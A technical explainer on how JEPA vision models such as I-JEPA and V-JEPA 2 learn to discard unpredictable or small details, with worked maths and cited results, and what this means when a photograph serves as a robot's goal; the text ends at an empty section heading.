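# What joint-embedding predictive models discard, and what that means for goals given as images

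## How joint-embedding predictive models learn, and why they are built to ignore detail

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is a machine-learning model that learns from images or video by predicting a numerical summary of a hidden part from the visible part. It does not have to reproduce the hidden pixels. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed the design in 2022, and researchers at Meta built I-JEPA for still images (2023), V-JEPA for video (2024) and the much larger V-JEPA 2 (2025). V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot planner built on V-JEPA 2, takes a photograph of the desired scene and searches for actions whose predicted result has a summary close to that of the photograph.

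A summary can leave out details. This may do no harm when the task is to recognise what a video shows, and LeCun regards the ability to leave out details as the main strength of the design. But when the summary of a photograph serves as a goal, the goal does not include anything the summary leaves out. How much this matters depends on which details training removes and whether the person who supplied the photograph cares about them.

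A photograph of a kitchen counter shows a mug that somebody has deliberately placed next to a kettle with its small indicator light on. It also shows the counter's wood grain, steam above the spout, and scattered crumbs. A feature of this scene is relevant to a request if the person making the request would judge two outcomes differently when they differ only in that feature. Someone who gives a robot this photograph as a goal almost certainly cares where the mug ends up and almost certainly does not want the crumbs copied one by one. The light is a harder case, since it covers only a handful of pixels but shows whether the kettle is heating.

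### Encoders, latents and predictors

The encoder is the network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called a latent (or a representation or embedding). I-JEPA and V-JEPA use a vision transformer as their encoder. It cuts the image into small square patches and computes one latent for each patch, using information from the other patches. The latent at the position of the kettle's light can therefore carry information about the rest of the kettle, and vice versa.

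Training such an encoder without human labels requires a task that can be built from the images alone. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), which introduced I-JEPA, describes two older families of tasks. Generative methods hide part of an image and train a network to restore the missing pixels. Invariance-based methods make two altered copies of one image, for example by cropping it or shifting its colours, and train the encoder to give both copies similar latents. An encoder is invariant to a change if the change leaves its latent the same. Designers choose the alterations by hand, and so decide what the encoder should disregard. For example, training an encoder to produce the same latent before and after a colour shift discourages it from recording colour. The paper points out that such choices can hurt performance on tasks that need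 the discarded information.

A JEPA hides part of the input, as generative methods do, but compares latents instead of pixels. What the encoder keeps depends on the data, the networks and how training hides parts of the input, since nobody specifies which changes it should ignore.

### One training step of I-JEPA

Suppose the training image shows the kitchen counter and measures 224 by 224 pixels. With patches 14 pixels wide, as in one of the larger I-JEPA models, it has 256 patches.

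The target encoder, a slowly updated copy of the main encoder, first processes the whole image and produces one latent per patch. The procedure then picks four rectangular blocks at random, each covering 15 to 20% of the image, and uses the latents inside them as targets. The paper calls it crucial that the hiding happens after the target encoder has processed the full image, so that the targets reflect the image's content at a high level.

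The procedure next selects the context, from which the model predicts the targets. It picks one large block covering 85 to 100% of the image and removes every patch that overlaps a target. The four targets can together cover up to four fifths of the image, so the remaining context may be quite irregular in shape. The main encoder processes only the visible patches that remain.

A smaller network, the predictor, receives the latents of the visible patches together with a marker for each patch that it has to fill in. The marker contains the position of the patch and nothing about its content. The predictor produces one guessed latent per hidden patch, and it runs four times, once for each target block. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is the squared distance between guesses and targets:

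$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\sum_{j\in B_i}\lVert \hat{s}_j - s_j\rVert_2^2$$

Here $B_i$ is the set of patches in the $i$-th target block, $\hat{s}_j$ is the predictor's prediction for patch $j$, and $s_j$ is the target encoder's latent for that patch.

If a target block falls on the lower half of the kettle, the predictor can infer much of the missing part's shape from the visible spout and handle, but little about whether the light is on. Steam makes it more likely that the light is on, but a kettle also steams just after it switches itself off. If the target latent records the state of the light, the predictor will therefore make errors that no amount of training can remove. The same is true if the latent records the position of each crumb. A latent that left out these details would be easier to predict.

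### Why the latents do not all become the same

The encoder could make prediction too easy by giving every image the same latent. The predictor could then guess it perfectly and the loss would be zero, but the latent would carry no information about the image. This is known as collapse. Generative methods that make a single prediction do not have this problem, because the pixels they must restore are fixed in advance.

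I-JEPA and V-JEPA guard against collapse by updating the target encoder differently from the rest of the model. At each step, training adjusts the predictor and the main encoder to reduce the prediction error. A stop-gradient operation prevents this error from adjusting the target encoder, so the model cannot lower its loss by directly pulling the targets towards the predictions. Instead, the target encoder's weights are an exponential moving average of the main encoder's weights, so at each step they keep most of their old value and take on a small share of the main encoder's new one.

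This works, but the reason is less clear. A constant latent would still bring the loss to zero, so the protection must come from how training proceeds, not from the loss formula. In *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, the V-JEPA paper, Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024) offer a hypothesis adapted from earlier work on images. If the predictor stays close to the best possible one for the current encoder, the encoder can reduce the remaining error only by extracting more information from the visible part. The slow copy is supposed to give the predictor time to stay that close.

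A second family of safeguards adds a term to the loss that rewards informative latents. One such term, SIGReg, pushes the latents of many inputs towards a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in every direction, which a collapsed encoder cannot produce. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, divides JEPAs in the same way and places I-JEPA and V-JEPA in the family that relies on a slow copy.

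Collapse can also be partial. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, the paper that set out the JEPA design, LeCun (2022) counts as collapse both a constant output and an encoder that is invariant over too wide a range of inputs. An encoder that gives the same latent whether the kettle's light is on or off has lost one of the distinctions that a fully collapsed encoder loses. Designers want the encoder to ignore some differences between inputs but not too many, and I-JEPA's loss has no term that limits how many it ignores.

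### V-JEPA and the hidden columns

V-JEPA applies the same procedure to short video clips. Each clip has 16 frames, with gaps between them, and spans about three seconds. A patch is now a small block of video, 16 by 16 pixels and two frames deep, so that a clip at the standard resolution has 1,568 of them. Bardes and colleagues write the loss as

$$\lVert P_\phi(E_\theta(x),\Delta_y) - \mathrm{sg}(\bar{E}_\theta(y))\rVert_1$$

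where $x$ is the visible part of the clip, $y$ the hidden part and $\Delta_y$ the positions of the hidden patches. $E_\theta$ is the encoder, $P_\phi$ the predictor and $\bar{E}_\theta$ the target encoder, and $\mathrm{sg}$ marks the stop-gradient. As in I-JEPA, the target encoder processes the full clip, and the procedure selects the hidden positions from its output. The distance is the sum of absolute differences and no longer the sum of squares, a change that made training more stable.

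The masks, which determine what is visible, differ more from I-JEPA's. One type combines eight random blocks, each about 15% of the frame, and the other combines two blocks of about 70% each. The blocks may overlap, and on average the two types hide around 90% of the clip, leaving the encoder about 160 patches. Each block stays in the same place in every frame. If it moved, or covered only a few frames, the model could often copy the missing content from a moment earlier or later, since most things in a video barely change within a fraction of a second.

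Each hidden region covers the same part of the frame throughout the clip, and so does each visible region. The model predicts the hidden patches from the surrounding visible patches at all times, including times after the moment being predicted. If a hand reaches into the hidden region and comes out holding a mug, the later frames show that a mug was there at the start. The model learns to fill in missing regions of a clip whose beginning and end are both partly visible. Forecasting is at most one part of this task, although JEPAs are often described as predicting the future.

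Whether a feature is predictable depends on the context the model is given, so the same feature of the kitchen counter can be easy to predict from one context and hard from another. If the model sees the frames of the last second, it can easily predict the position of the mug, since mugs stay where they are. It can also predict the crumbs, the wood grain and, for most of the time that the kettle is heating, the light, which leaves only the steam hard to predict. If the model sees only the surrounding patches, with the region itself hidden in every frame, it can do little better than guess at the light and the crumbs. It can infer the rough direction of the grain but not its exact lines. Even the mug may be impossible to infer if it lies entirely inside the hidden column and casts no shadow outside it.

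How hard a detail is to predict depends on the context the model is given. The usual examples of unpredictable detail, blades of grass and drifting steam, don't show this because they are hard to predict from almost any context. A small, steady light is hard to predict in V-JEPA's training, but it would be among the easiest things to predict for a model trained to predict the next frame.

### What V-JEPA 2 changed

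*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) kept the loss and the masking strategy but enlarged nearly everything else. The training set grew from 2 million to 22 million samples, including more than a million hours of video. The encoder grew from 300 million to over a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and training from 90,000 to 252,000 steps. In the last phase, the clips became longer and sharper, up to 64 frames at 384 pixels. These changes raised average accuracy on six tests of recognising actions and objects by 4 percentage points, to 88.2%. The tests involve identifying what is going on in a video or what an image shows, so they measure how well the model captures the main content but barely test whether it captures small details such as an indicator light.

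Still images made up a quarter of the sampling weight in training, and the researchers turned each one into a video by repeating it 16 times. The task for these videos is practically the same as I-JEPA's, because the repeated frames add no information. A photograph is therefore a kind of input the encoder was trained on.

V-JEPA 2-AC comes from a second stage, in which the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on robot videos to compute the next frame's latent from earlier frames and the robot's actions. This context is quite different from the one in the filling-in stage, but because the encoder was frozen, it did not change what the latents contain.

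Some of the researchers behind these models have since left Meta. LeCun left in late 2025, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), and his start-up, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion in funding. AMI Labs lists Mike Rabbat, who helped build V-JEPA 2, as part of its founding team. Work also continues outside the company, and LeCun said in a lecture at Brown that over 1,300 papers mention the architecture. A recent paper, *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026), trains a single model to both predict latents and choose actions. On tasks that involve contact with objects, the model succeeded 89.7% of the time, compared with 28.6% for earlier JEPA planners. Training the two together lets the robot's actions influence what the latents contain, which isn't possible in V-JEPA 2-AC because its encoder is frozen.

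### LeCun's case for leaving things out

LeCun's argument starts from the limits of prediction, and his 2022 paper lists seven sources of uncertainty. Three come from the world, which may be random, chaotic or only partly observable. The other four come from the observer: imperfect sensors, a representation that may lack information needed for a prediction, limited model capacity and limited training data. More data and larger networks reduce some of the uncertainty that comes from the observer, but not the uncertainty that comes from the world. For example, a model can't predict where each leaf of a tree will be after ten seconds of wind, however much computing it uses.

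A model that predicts pixels must output something for every leaf, however unpredictable its motion. Dawid and LeCun (2023) explain in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* that if the model makes a single prediction, training drives it towards the average of all the possible pictures, which is a blur. The model could instead represent the whole range of possible pictures, but they consider a probability distribution over all images intractable. Either way, the model uses computation on details that nobody could predict. Bardes and colleagues likewise write that prediction in pixel space ties up capacity and computation in low-level detail. LeCun's typical examples of this waste are the texture of a carpet, leaves in the wind and ripples on a pond.

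The positive half of the argument is that a more abstract description allows prediction further ahead because it leaves out unpredictable details. A driver cannot foresee every manoeuvre of the next half hour, since those depend on traffic lights and other cars, but can say fairly well when the car will arrive. LeCun (2025), in lecture slides from September, compares this with physics, where progress often means finding the few state variables that allow prediction. On this view, an encoder that drops the ripples describes the pond better and supports planning over longer periods.

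The weakest part of this otherwise strong argument is its claim about rival models. In the Brown lecture, LeCun says that token-based generative models "simply do not work" on continuous, noisy data such as video. But World Labs' *Atlas*, a generative model released in September 2026, produces up to a minute of high-resolution video that stays consistent in three dimensions. It avoids blur by generating one plausible version of the scene instead of averaging over all of them. The objection about wasted effort still stands, because a planner that compares thousands of possible actions may do better without predicting details such as the carpet.

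The 2022 proposal also contained two safeguards. It required the latents to carry as much information as possible about the input, so that the encoder would drop no more than prediction requires. It also gave the predictor an additional input for whatever the context leaves open. (LeCun calls this input a latent variable, though it is not a latent in the sense of an encoder's output.) If a car approaches a fork in the road, the additional input can take one value for each branch, so the model need not discard which way the car turns. I-JEPA and V-JEPA have neither safeguard in this form. Their loss has no separate term for information, and the only additional input to the predictor is the position of the hidden patches. An unpredictable turn at the fork therefore adds to the prediction error unless the encoder leaves it out.

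### "Unpredictable" and "irrelevant"

LeCun and his colleagues describe the details that a JEPA discards in two ways. When they explain the mechanism, they mostly call the details unpredictable. The 2022 paper says that the model can ignore details that are "not easily predictable", Assran and colleagues write of "unpredictable details" such as blades of grass, and the AMI Labs website uses the same phrase. When they explain the benefit, they often call the details "irrelevant". The 2022 paper uses that word for details the encoder eliminates, such as the trees beside a road and the texture of the sidewalk, while the I-JEPA paper uses "unnecessary".

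The words "irrelevant" and "unpredictable" sometimes appear side by side. The V-JEPA paper has "irrelevant or unpredictable", and LeCun's slides of 2025 and 2026 have "irrelevant and unpredictable". The 2022 paper comes closest to treating them as the same thing. It first says that a JEPA can remove irrelevant details to make its latents more predictable, continues with "In other words", and two sentences later says that the unpredictable details disappear. The two ideas are connected only by examples, without an argument. Leaves are hard to predict and don't matter to a driver, and the same is true of carpet texture for a person crossing the room.

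In other examples from the same body of work, the unpredictable detail is also important. Which way the car turns at the fork is unpredictable, and it is the first thing the driver behind would want to know. According to 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a Chinese account of LeCun's keynote at a computer-vision conference in September 2026, he called pixel prediction a false problem. If a camera points at the corner of a room, the next frame depends on whether somebody walks in or the light changes, and the current frame does not contain that information. This illustrates unpredictability well, but most people would not want a household robot to overlook a person walking into the room.

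LeCun's lecture notes with Dawid also describe the details needed for a decision as "task-dependent". Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes a separate module in the original proposal, the configurator, that would prepare the perception system to extract what matters for the task at hand. How to build and train it was an open question. LeCun's 2022 paper adds a simpler method. According to the paper, the architecture of the encoders and the predictor implicitly determines what counts as predictable, and it would be useful to steer the latents towards a class of tasks by training extra outputs to predict variables known to matter for those tasks. For the kitchen counter, such an output might predict whether the kettle is on. V-JEPA 2's training loss includes no such output and measures only how well the predictor fills in the hidden latents.

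## Theory: how the training loss drops what cannot be predicted

That loss has no term for detail or noise, so it isn't obvious that minimising it removes either. The effect is easiest to see in a patch simple enough to work out by hand.

### A patch with two bits

Suppose a hidden patch of the kitchen photograph has only two features. The first, $A$, is +1 if the kettle is black and −1 if it is white, and the visible spout and handle settle which. The second, $C$, is +1 if the kettle's light is on and −1 if it is off. Suppose also that the visible patches give no hint about the light, so that for the predictor it is a fair coin flip. The encoder summarises the patch in a single number,

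$$s=\alpha A+\beta C,$$

where the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, neither of them negative, set how strongly it records the colour and the light.

The predictor can work out $A$ from the context but not $C$. Under the squared distance that I-JEPA uses, its best guess is $\alpha A$, halfway between the two values that $s$ might have. The guess misses by $\beta$ every time, so the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,(s-\alpha A)^2=\beta^2.$$

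With V-JEPA's absolute distance, the loss is $\beta$. Because the context does not contain the missing information, a better predictor cannot reduce this error, but a different encoder can reduce it by making $\beta$ smaller.

If both weights could change freely, the loss would be lowest at $\alpha=\beta=0$, which is collapse. Fixing the total variance of the latent at $\alpha^2+\beta^2=1$ prevents this. An encoder that records colour and light equally strongly then has a squared error of 0.5, and one with $\beta=0.1$ has an error of 0.01. The loss reaches zero at $\beta=0$, where the latent is the same whether the light is on or off.

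If the predictor also knows the light's state in the previous frame, and the light keeps that state 99% of the time, the squared error falls from $\beta^2$ to about $0.04\beta^2$.

The result also depends on the latent having only one number. Its variance is fixed, so recording the light would leave less variance for the colour. If the latent had two numbers, and training required each to have a variance of one and the two to be uncorrelated, a linear encoder would have to record the light as well, even if this increased the prediction error.

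### What V-JEPA's own derivation covers

Bardes and colleagues give a short derivation in support of their hypothesis about why V-JEPA does not collapse. It treats the latent as a single number and leaves out the positions of the hidden patches. If $Y$ is the target encoder's latent, the guess with the smallest average absolute error is the conditional median:

$$P^\star(E_\theta(x))=\mathrm{median}\big(Y\mid E_\theta(x)\big).$$

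With this predictor, the loss is the average distance between $Y$ and its median given what the encoder has extracted from the visible part. The paper calls this the median absolute deviation, although it is strictly a mean. Gradient descent trains the encoder to reduce this distance, and the paper concludes that the encoder must capture as much information about the video as possible.

In the two-bit patch, take $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.6$. The average error is 0.6 if the encoder extracts the kettle's colour from the visible patches and 0.8 if it does not, so training pushes the encoder to extract the colour, as the derivation implies. But if the two weights are swapped, the error is 0.8 either way, and extracting the colour doesn't help. This result is peculiar to two-valued features under absolute error, but it shows that "as much information as it can" is too strong, because extracting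 information helps only if it narrows down the target.

The light's weight $\beta$ is part of the target encoder, which the derivation treats as given. Changing the context encoder at that step cannot lower $\beta$, so the light stays in the target and keeps adding to the error. The derivation explains why the encoder would retain information but not why it would discard any, so LeCun's claim that a JEPA eliminates unpredictable detail needs a further argument.

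### How a detail fades when no gradient reaches the target

The further argument relies on the target encoder being a copy of the main encoder. Because the masks are random, the kettle's light is sometimes hidden and sometimes visible. When it is visible, the main encoder may record it and pass it to the predictor. If the light doesn't help predict the hidden patches, it only adds noise to the predictions. Training can reduce that noise by lowering the weight that the predictor or the main encoder gives to the light. Any reduction in the main encoder then passes to the target encoder through the moving average.

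*The Predictability Bias of Joint-Embedding Predictive Learning in Medical Imaging* (2026) analyses training one update at a time, with the targets fixed during each update and the slow copy of the encoder following afterwards. The copy's slowness delays the loss of a feature but does not prevent it. If each step moves the copy's weights 0.1% of the way towards the main encoder's, half of a lasting change in the main encoder reaches the copy within about 700 steps, a small fraction of the 252,000 steps for which V-JEPA 2 trained.

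Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, is a second route. A feature that helps prediction regrows against this pressure, while a useless one fades. *Towards Demystifying Representation Learning with Non-contrastive Self-supervision* (2021) derives a threshold for a simplified model that learns from two altered copies of each image. If $\eta$ is the strength of the weight decay, a feature disappears when the alterations give it a variance above

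$$\frac{1}{4\eta}-1,$$

and otherwise remains. At $\eta=0.05$ the threshold is 4, so a feature with a variance of 1 remains. At $\eta=0.2$ the threshold is 0.25 and the same feature vanishes. From $\eta=0.25$ upwards even features that the alterations leave untouched vanish. In a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, stronger weight decay left fewer directions in which the latents varied appreciably. V-JEPA's training also uses weight decay, so what its encoder keeps may depend partly on a setting that researchers tune for accuracy.

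### Deep linear networks

In *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024) solved the training process exactly for a simpler encoder, a deep linear network that multiplies its input by $L$ matrices in sequence with no nonlinearity between them. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the chain learns differently because training adjusts all the matrices at once. As in V-JEPA, a stop-gradient blocks the target side, but the same encoder processes both context and target, with no slowly updated copy.

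The data consist of separate features, each of which appears in both context and target. A feature's covariance $\lambda$ measures how strongly its values in context and target vary together. Its regression coefficient $\rho$ is the average rise in the target value when the context value rises by one, and it equals $\lambda/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the feature's variance in the context. A feature that is noisy in the context has a low $\rho$ even if its covariance is large.

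If $w$ is the strength with which the encoder records a feature, it changes during training according to

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\lambda\,w^{3-1/L}-\sigma^2w^3.$$

The first term makes the feature grow to the extent that context and target share it. The second shrinks it in proportion to its variance. For a network that reconstructs the target's raw values, the equation is identical except that the first exponent is $2-1/L$. Growth and shrinkage balance at

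$$w_{\text{JEPA}}=\rho^{L},\qquad w_{\text{reconstruction}}=\rho^{L/(L+1)}.$$

In a five-layer JEPA, a feature with $\rho=0.9$ reaches a strength of 0.59 and one with $\rho=0.5$ reaches 0.03, a ratio of about 19 to 1. With reconstruction, the same features reach 0.92 and 0.56. With one layer, the JEPA ratio would be only 1.8 to 1, so most of the suppression comes from depth.

The proof assumes that $\lambda$ is positive, but the equation also indicates what happens as $\lambda$ approaches zero, as in the case of the coin flip. The growth term vanishes, leaving only $-\sigma^2w^3$. A feature with a variance of 1 that starts at strength 1 then follows $w=1/\sqrt{1+2t}$, so it halves by time 1.5 but takes until about time 50 to fall to a tenth. A completely unpredictable feature therefore fades even though no gradient reaches the target, but it fades more slowly as it weakens, so some of it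 would remain after a finite amount of training.

The order in which a network learns features matters for the same reason. Littwin and colleagues trained both kinds of network on random data in which the features with the largest covariance had the lowest regression coefficients. The reconstruction network learned the features with large covariance first, while the JEPA learned them in the opposite order. The result held when they replaced the special starting weights used in the proof with ordinary random ones. If training stops early, the two networks may have learned almost entirely different features from the same data.

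The paper also works out a simple model of video, in which the context is one frame and the target is the next. Each feature is a fixed image pattern whose brightness varies over time, with random noise on top. If $q$ is the size of the pattern (the sum of its squared pixel values), $r$ the variance of the noise and $\gamma$ the correlation of its brightness from one frame to the next, then

$$\lambda=\gamma q,\qquad \rho=\frac{\gamma q}{q+r}.$$

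To apply these formulas to the kettle's light, suppose the kettle has a size of 1 and the light a size of 0.01, and both have a noise variance of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.99 between frames. Apart from the noise, the light is then as steady as the kettle. In a five-layer JEPA, however, the kettle ends at a strength of 0.90 and the light at 0.03. The light also takes about a hundred times as long to appear, because learning time is roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$. A reconstruction network would take just as long to learn the light, but the light would end at a strength of 0.56. A JEPA can therefore lose a detail that is easy to predict if the detail is small and noise of similar size covers it.

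Littwin and colleagues' theory is limited to linear networks and features that do not mix, and they expect data of real interest to depart considerably from this setting. They also suggest that the same preference for predictable features could leave JEPAs vulnerable to spurious or slow ones.

### When predicting latents beats reconstruction

The comparison with reconstruction matters because LeCun's case for JEPAs rests on it. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which each approach works better. Its model is also linear, but it has no predictor and no slow copy. The encoder maps two altered copies of an input to latents that are as close as possible, while keeping the numbers in the latent uncorrelated and equal in size. The reconstruction method recovers the original input from one altered copy. A poster for the paper lists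 JEPA among the joint-embedding methods, although the paper's formula for these methods leaves out much of what distinguishes JEPA.

The analysis divides the input into important components and noise components, and assumes that using only the important ones gives the best performance on later tasks. The noise is Gaussian, and the alterations add more Gaussian noise. The encoder has room for exactly as many components as there are important ones, so it succeeds if it ranks every important component above every noise component.

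With unlimited data, their solutions amount to a simple ranking. Let $v$ be the variance of a component in the data and $u$ the variance that the alterations add to it. Then the two methods keep the components with the largest values of

$$\frac{v}{v+u}\ \text{(joint embedding)},\qquad \frac{v^2}{v+u}\ \text{(reconstruction)}.$$

Joint embedding compares how much the alterations change a component with how much that component varies without them. The component's absolute size therefore cancels out, although it matters under reconstruction.

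For example, an important component might have variance $v=1$, to which the alterations add $u=0.1$, while a noise component has variance 100. Joint embedding drops the noise if the alterations add more than 10 to its variance, but reconstruction drops it only if they add more than 10,900. When the noise is weak, with a variance of 0.5, reconstruction has the advantage. It ranks the important component first even if the alterations add nothing to the noise, while joint embedding still needs them to add more than 0.05.

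More data doesn't remove these requirements. A network that learns from labels can overcome badly chosen alterations with enough examples, because the same label appears with many different values of the noise, but neither of the two unsupervised methods can. In the kettle example, a light that changes a great deal between the two copies gets a low rank however important it is, because the ranking contains no term for importance. It would keep that rank if the training set were ten times larger.

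Van Assel and colleagues tested the theory on images with increasing amounts of pixelation, noise or blur. They measured how well a simple classifier could recognise objects from the frozen latents. From the mildest to the most severe corruption, the accuracy of MAE, a reconstruction method, fell by 25.1% on average. For DINO and BYOL, which compare latents, it fell by 10.5% and 12.4%. The result fits the theory, but DINO and BYOL rely on hand-chosen alterations, and the networks differed in design.

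In a more relevant comparison, Bardes and colleagues trained two copies of the same network with the same masks on the same videos, one to predict latents and the other to predict pixels. A classifier on the frozen latents recognised 73.7% of everyday actions with the latent-predicting network and 68.6% with the pixel-predicting one. For object recognition in photographs, the figures were 74.8% and 73.3%. On a test that depends on motion rather than on which objects appear, they were 66.2% and 66.0%. Predicting latents therefore gave an advantage, but its size varied by task, and these tests, too, barely measure small details.

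### Static detail costs nothing to predict

If a detail adds more to the training loss the harder it is to predict, then a detail that never changes should add nothing. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) proves this for models that predict the next frame's latent from the current latent and the robot's action. H-JEPA itself is a stack of such models, each predicting over a longer interval than the one before.

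The proof divides a video into a background that stays constant throughout an episode, objects the agent controls, and distractors that move unpredictably whatever the agent does. A clock or fan that moves predictably behaves like background in the proof. If an encoder records only the background, its latent is the same in every frame of an episode, so the predictor can return its input unchanged with zero prediction error.

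A safeguard such as SIGReg, which requires the latents to follow a bell-shaped distribution, does not rule this out. The encoder can assign a different latent to each background, chosen so that the latents of all the episodes together have exactly the required distribution. The same is true of any safeguard that examines only the distribution of single latents and not how they change over time. The proof needs an unlimited variety of backgrounds, but with a large finite number the difference would be too small for the test to detect.

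A second theorem gives the price of everything else. If $z_t$ is the latent at time $t$, $a_t$ the action and $\xi_t$ the complete state of the scene, including whatever the encoder ignores, then for every predictor $F$

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert F(z_t,a_t)-z_{t+1}\rVert^2\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Var}(z_{t+1}\mid\xi_t,a_t).$$

The right-hand side is the variance that would remain in the next latent even given complete knowledge of the present. It is zero for the background and positive for any feature that the latent records and that depends on new randomness, such as the position of an object that might slip out of the gripper. It generalizes the $\beta^2$ of the two-bit patch.

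A robot arm whose movement follows exactly from its position and the action also adds no prediction error, so the theorem does not determine whether an encoder will keep the arm or the background. Zhang and colleagues trained on DROID, a collection of real robot videos in which the scene changes from episode to episode, and their encoders mostly kept the background. In all fifteen runs with SIGReg as the only safeguard, replacing the robot's actions with those from another episode changed the predictions by less than 5%. In the runs that lasted more than fifty passes through the data, differences between frames of the same episode made up only 0.8 to 1.6% of the variance in the latents. Stronger SIGReg delayed this outcome but did not prevent it.

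The remedy was an additional loss that trains a small network to predict the action from two consecutive latents, which is impossible if the latents contain only background. In simulated tasks with a fixed camera and a single scene, the model did not need this loss, because a background that never varies cannot supply the required spread. Earlier small experiments with moving dots also showed that the outcome depends on whether the background stays fixed.

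When the goal is a photograph, this failure is in a sense worse than losing the light, because the encoder may use most of its capacity to represent the wood grain and wallpaper, which the robot cannot change, and have little left for the mug.

### Which assumptions hold for V-JEPA 2

V-JEPA 2 meets the most important condition for the fading argument. The same encoder produces the context and target latents, except that the target latents come from a copy that is updated slowly, and random masking puts the same kinds of content sometimes in the context and sometimes in the target. Littwin and colleagues' model has no slow copy, but this makes little difference to the end result of training, because once the encoder stops changing and the copy catches up, the two are identical.

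The theory also assumes that the encoder is linear and that features are independent, and neither assumption holds. V-JEPA 2's encoder is a vision transformer, which is far from linear. It could use the same numbers to record the light when a kettle is in view and something else when none is, so features may compete less for space than they would in a latent with a single number. Real features are not independent either. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg point out in *Predictive Closure* (2026) that Littwin and colleagues assume independence, as does Van Assel's 2026 post *Feature selection in world models*. They argue that JEPAs select features as sets, so an unpredictable feature may survive if it helps to predict others.

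The two-bit calculation and Van Assel and colleagues' constraint both fix the variance of the latents, but no term in V-JEPA 2's loss does. Littwin and colleagues' result does not need such a constraint because it comes from how training proceeds, so their model is the closest of the three to V-JEPA 2.

These models all leave out that V-JEPA 2's target latents also depend on the patch's visible surroundings. The encoder could lower the loss by filling each latent with facts the predictor can infer about the handle, the counter or the room, and keeping less of what the patch itself shows. The two-bit patch example understates this possibility because both of its features belong to the patch.

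The result about static detail applies only partly to V-JEPA 2. It assumes that the predictor has the latent of an earlier frame, but V-JEPA 2's masks hide the same region throughout the clip. H-JEPA can predict a crumb that never moves without error, whereas V-JEPA 2 can do little better than guess whether the crumb is there when the mask covers it. V-JEPA 2 can still easily predict static features that show everywhere in the frame, such as the lighting of the room, the sharpness of the camera or the general style of the kitchen. In V-JEPA 2-AC's second stage, static detail does add almost nothing to the predictor's loss, but the encoder is frozen, so it cannot drop the mug or the arm to make room for more background.

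## Theory and tests: when an unpredictable feature is kept

In the models above, whether a feature is kept depends only on how well the context predicts it, so the kettle's light should fade from the latents. These models leave out what the light might help to predict. If it shows whether steam is on its way, it may be worth encoding even when the context gives no hint about the light itself. An additional input that gives the predictor what the context lacks can also preserve such a feature. So can a regulariser, a term in the loss that requires the latents to stay varied.

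### Features that help predict other features

Levy and colleagues analyse a JEPA that predicts the next frame's latent from the current one. Let $S$ be a set of features, such as the state of the light and the amount of steam, and let $Y_t(S)$ be their values at time $t$. Entropy, written $H$, measures in bits how uncertain a quantity is. The mutual information $I$ of two quantities is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. According to the paper's main result, an ideally trained encoder records a set

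$$S^\star\in\underset{S\ \text{feasible}}{\arg\max}\; I\big(Y_t(S);Y_{t+1}(S)\big).$$

A set of features is feasible if some encoder can record all of them and the set's entropy equals that of the latent. Adding a feature with new information therefore requires dropping another. The paper calls the selected feasible set the predictive closure.

The proof starts from the regulariser, which gives the latents of every encoder the same distribution $P$ and so the same entropy $H(P)$. If the prediction errors are bell-shaped with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of the latent's $k$ dimensions, the mutual information of successive latents $Z_t$ and $Z_{t+1}$ is

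$$I(Z_t;Z_{t+1})=H(P)-\tfrac{k}{2}\log(2\pi e\,\sigma^2)-c,$$

where $c$ is a rounding constant that is the same for all encoders. Only $\sigma^2$ differs between encoders, so the one with the smallest prediction error has the greatest mutual information. The last step replaces the latent with the set of features that can be read from it, since each determines the other.

Maximising the mutual information is the same as minimising the sum of two terms, where $X_t$ is the complete current frame:

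$$\underbrace{H\big(Y_{t+1}(S)\mid X_t\big)}_{\text{aleatoric uncertainty}}+\underbrace{I\big(X_t;Y_{t+1}(S)\mid Y_t(S)\big)}_{\text{predictive leakage}}.$$

Aleatoric uncertainty is what remains unknown about the next values of the recorded features even given the whole current frame. Predictive leakage is the information about those values that is in the current frame but not in the recorded features. Recording an unpredictable feature increases aleatoric uncertainty, but it can reduce predictive leakage by more. If the feature doesn't help predict any other recorded feature, it only increases the uncertainty. Levy and colleagues use this to explain why a coin-flip cue in another study was barely decodable, although it determined which action earned a reward.

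### A traffic light in numbers

The paper's main example is a traffic light next to two photographs, A and B. At every step, a new photograph replaces one of them and the other stays. With probability $q$ the light determines which one is replaced (green for A, red for B), and otherwise a coin flip does. The light's next colour is always an independent coin flip, so recording the light uses one bit of the latent and adds one bit of aleatoric uncertainty, whatever the value of $q$. The light correctly indicates which photograph will be replaced with probability $(1+q)/2$, so knowing its colour reduces uncertainty about the replacement by 0 bits at $q=0$, 0.19 bits at $q=0.5$ and 1 bit at $q=1$.

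To see when the light is worth keeping, suppose each photograph has only two yes-or-no features, a new photograph's features are coin flips, and the latent has room for three bits. Without the light, the best choice is to keep both features of one photograph and one feature of the other. The alternative is to keep the light and one feature of each photograph.

| Recorded set | $q=0$: uncertainty + leakage | $q=1$: uncertainty + leakage |
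|---|---|---|
| Three photograph features | 2.16 + 0 = 2.16 bits | 1.50 + 0.66 = 2.16 bits |
| Two photograph features and the light | 2.50 + 0 = 2.50 bits | 2.00 + 0 = 2.00 bits |

At $q=0$ the light is pure noise and the encoder does better without it. At $q=1$ the light's next colour is just as random, but an encoder that omits the light loses 0.66 bits to leakage, and the set with the light has the lower total. The light displaces a third photograph feature only when $q$ is above about 0.89, so in this example it has to be quite a reliable guide to be kept.

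### The collage experiments

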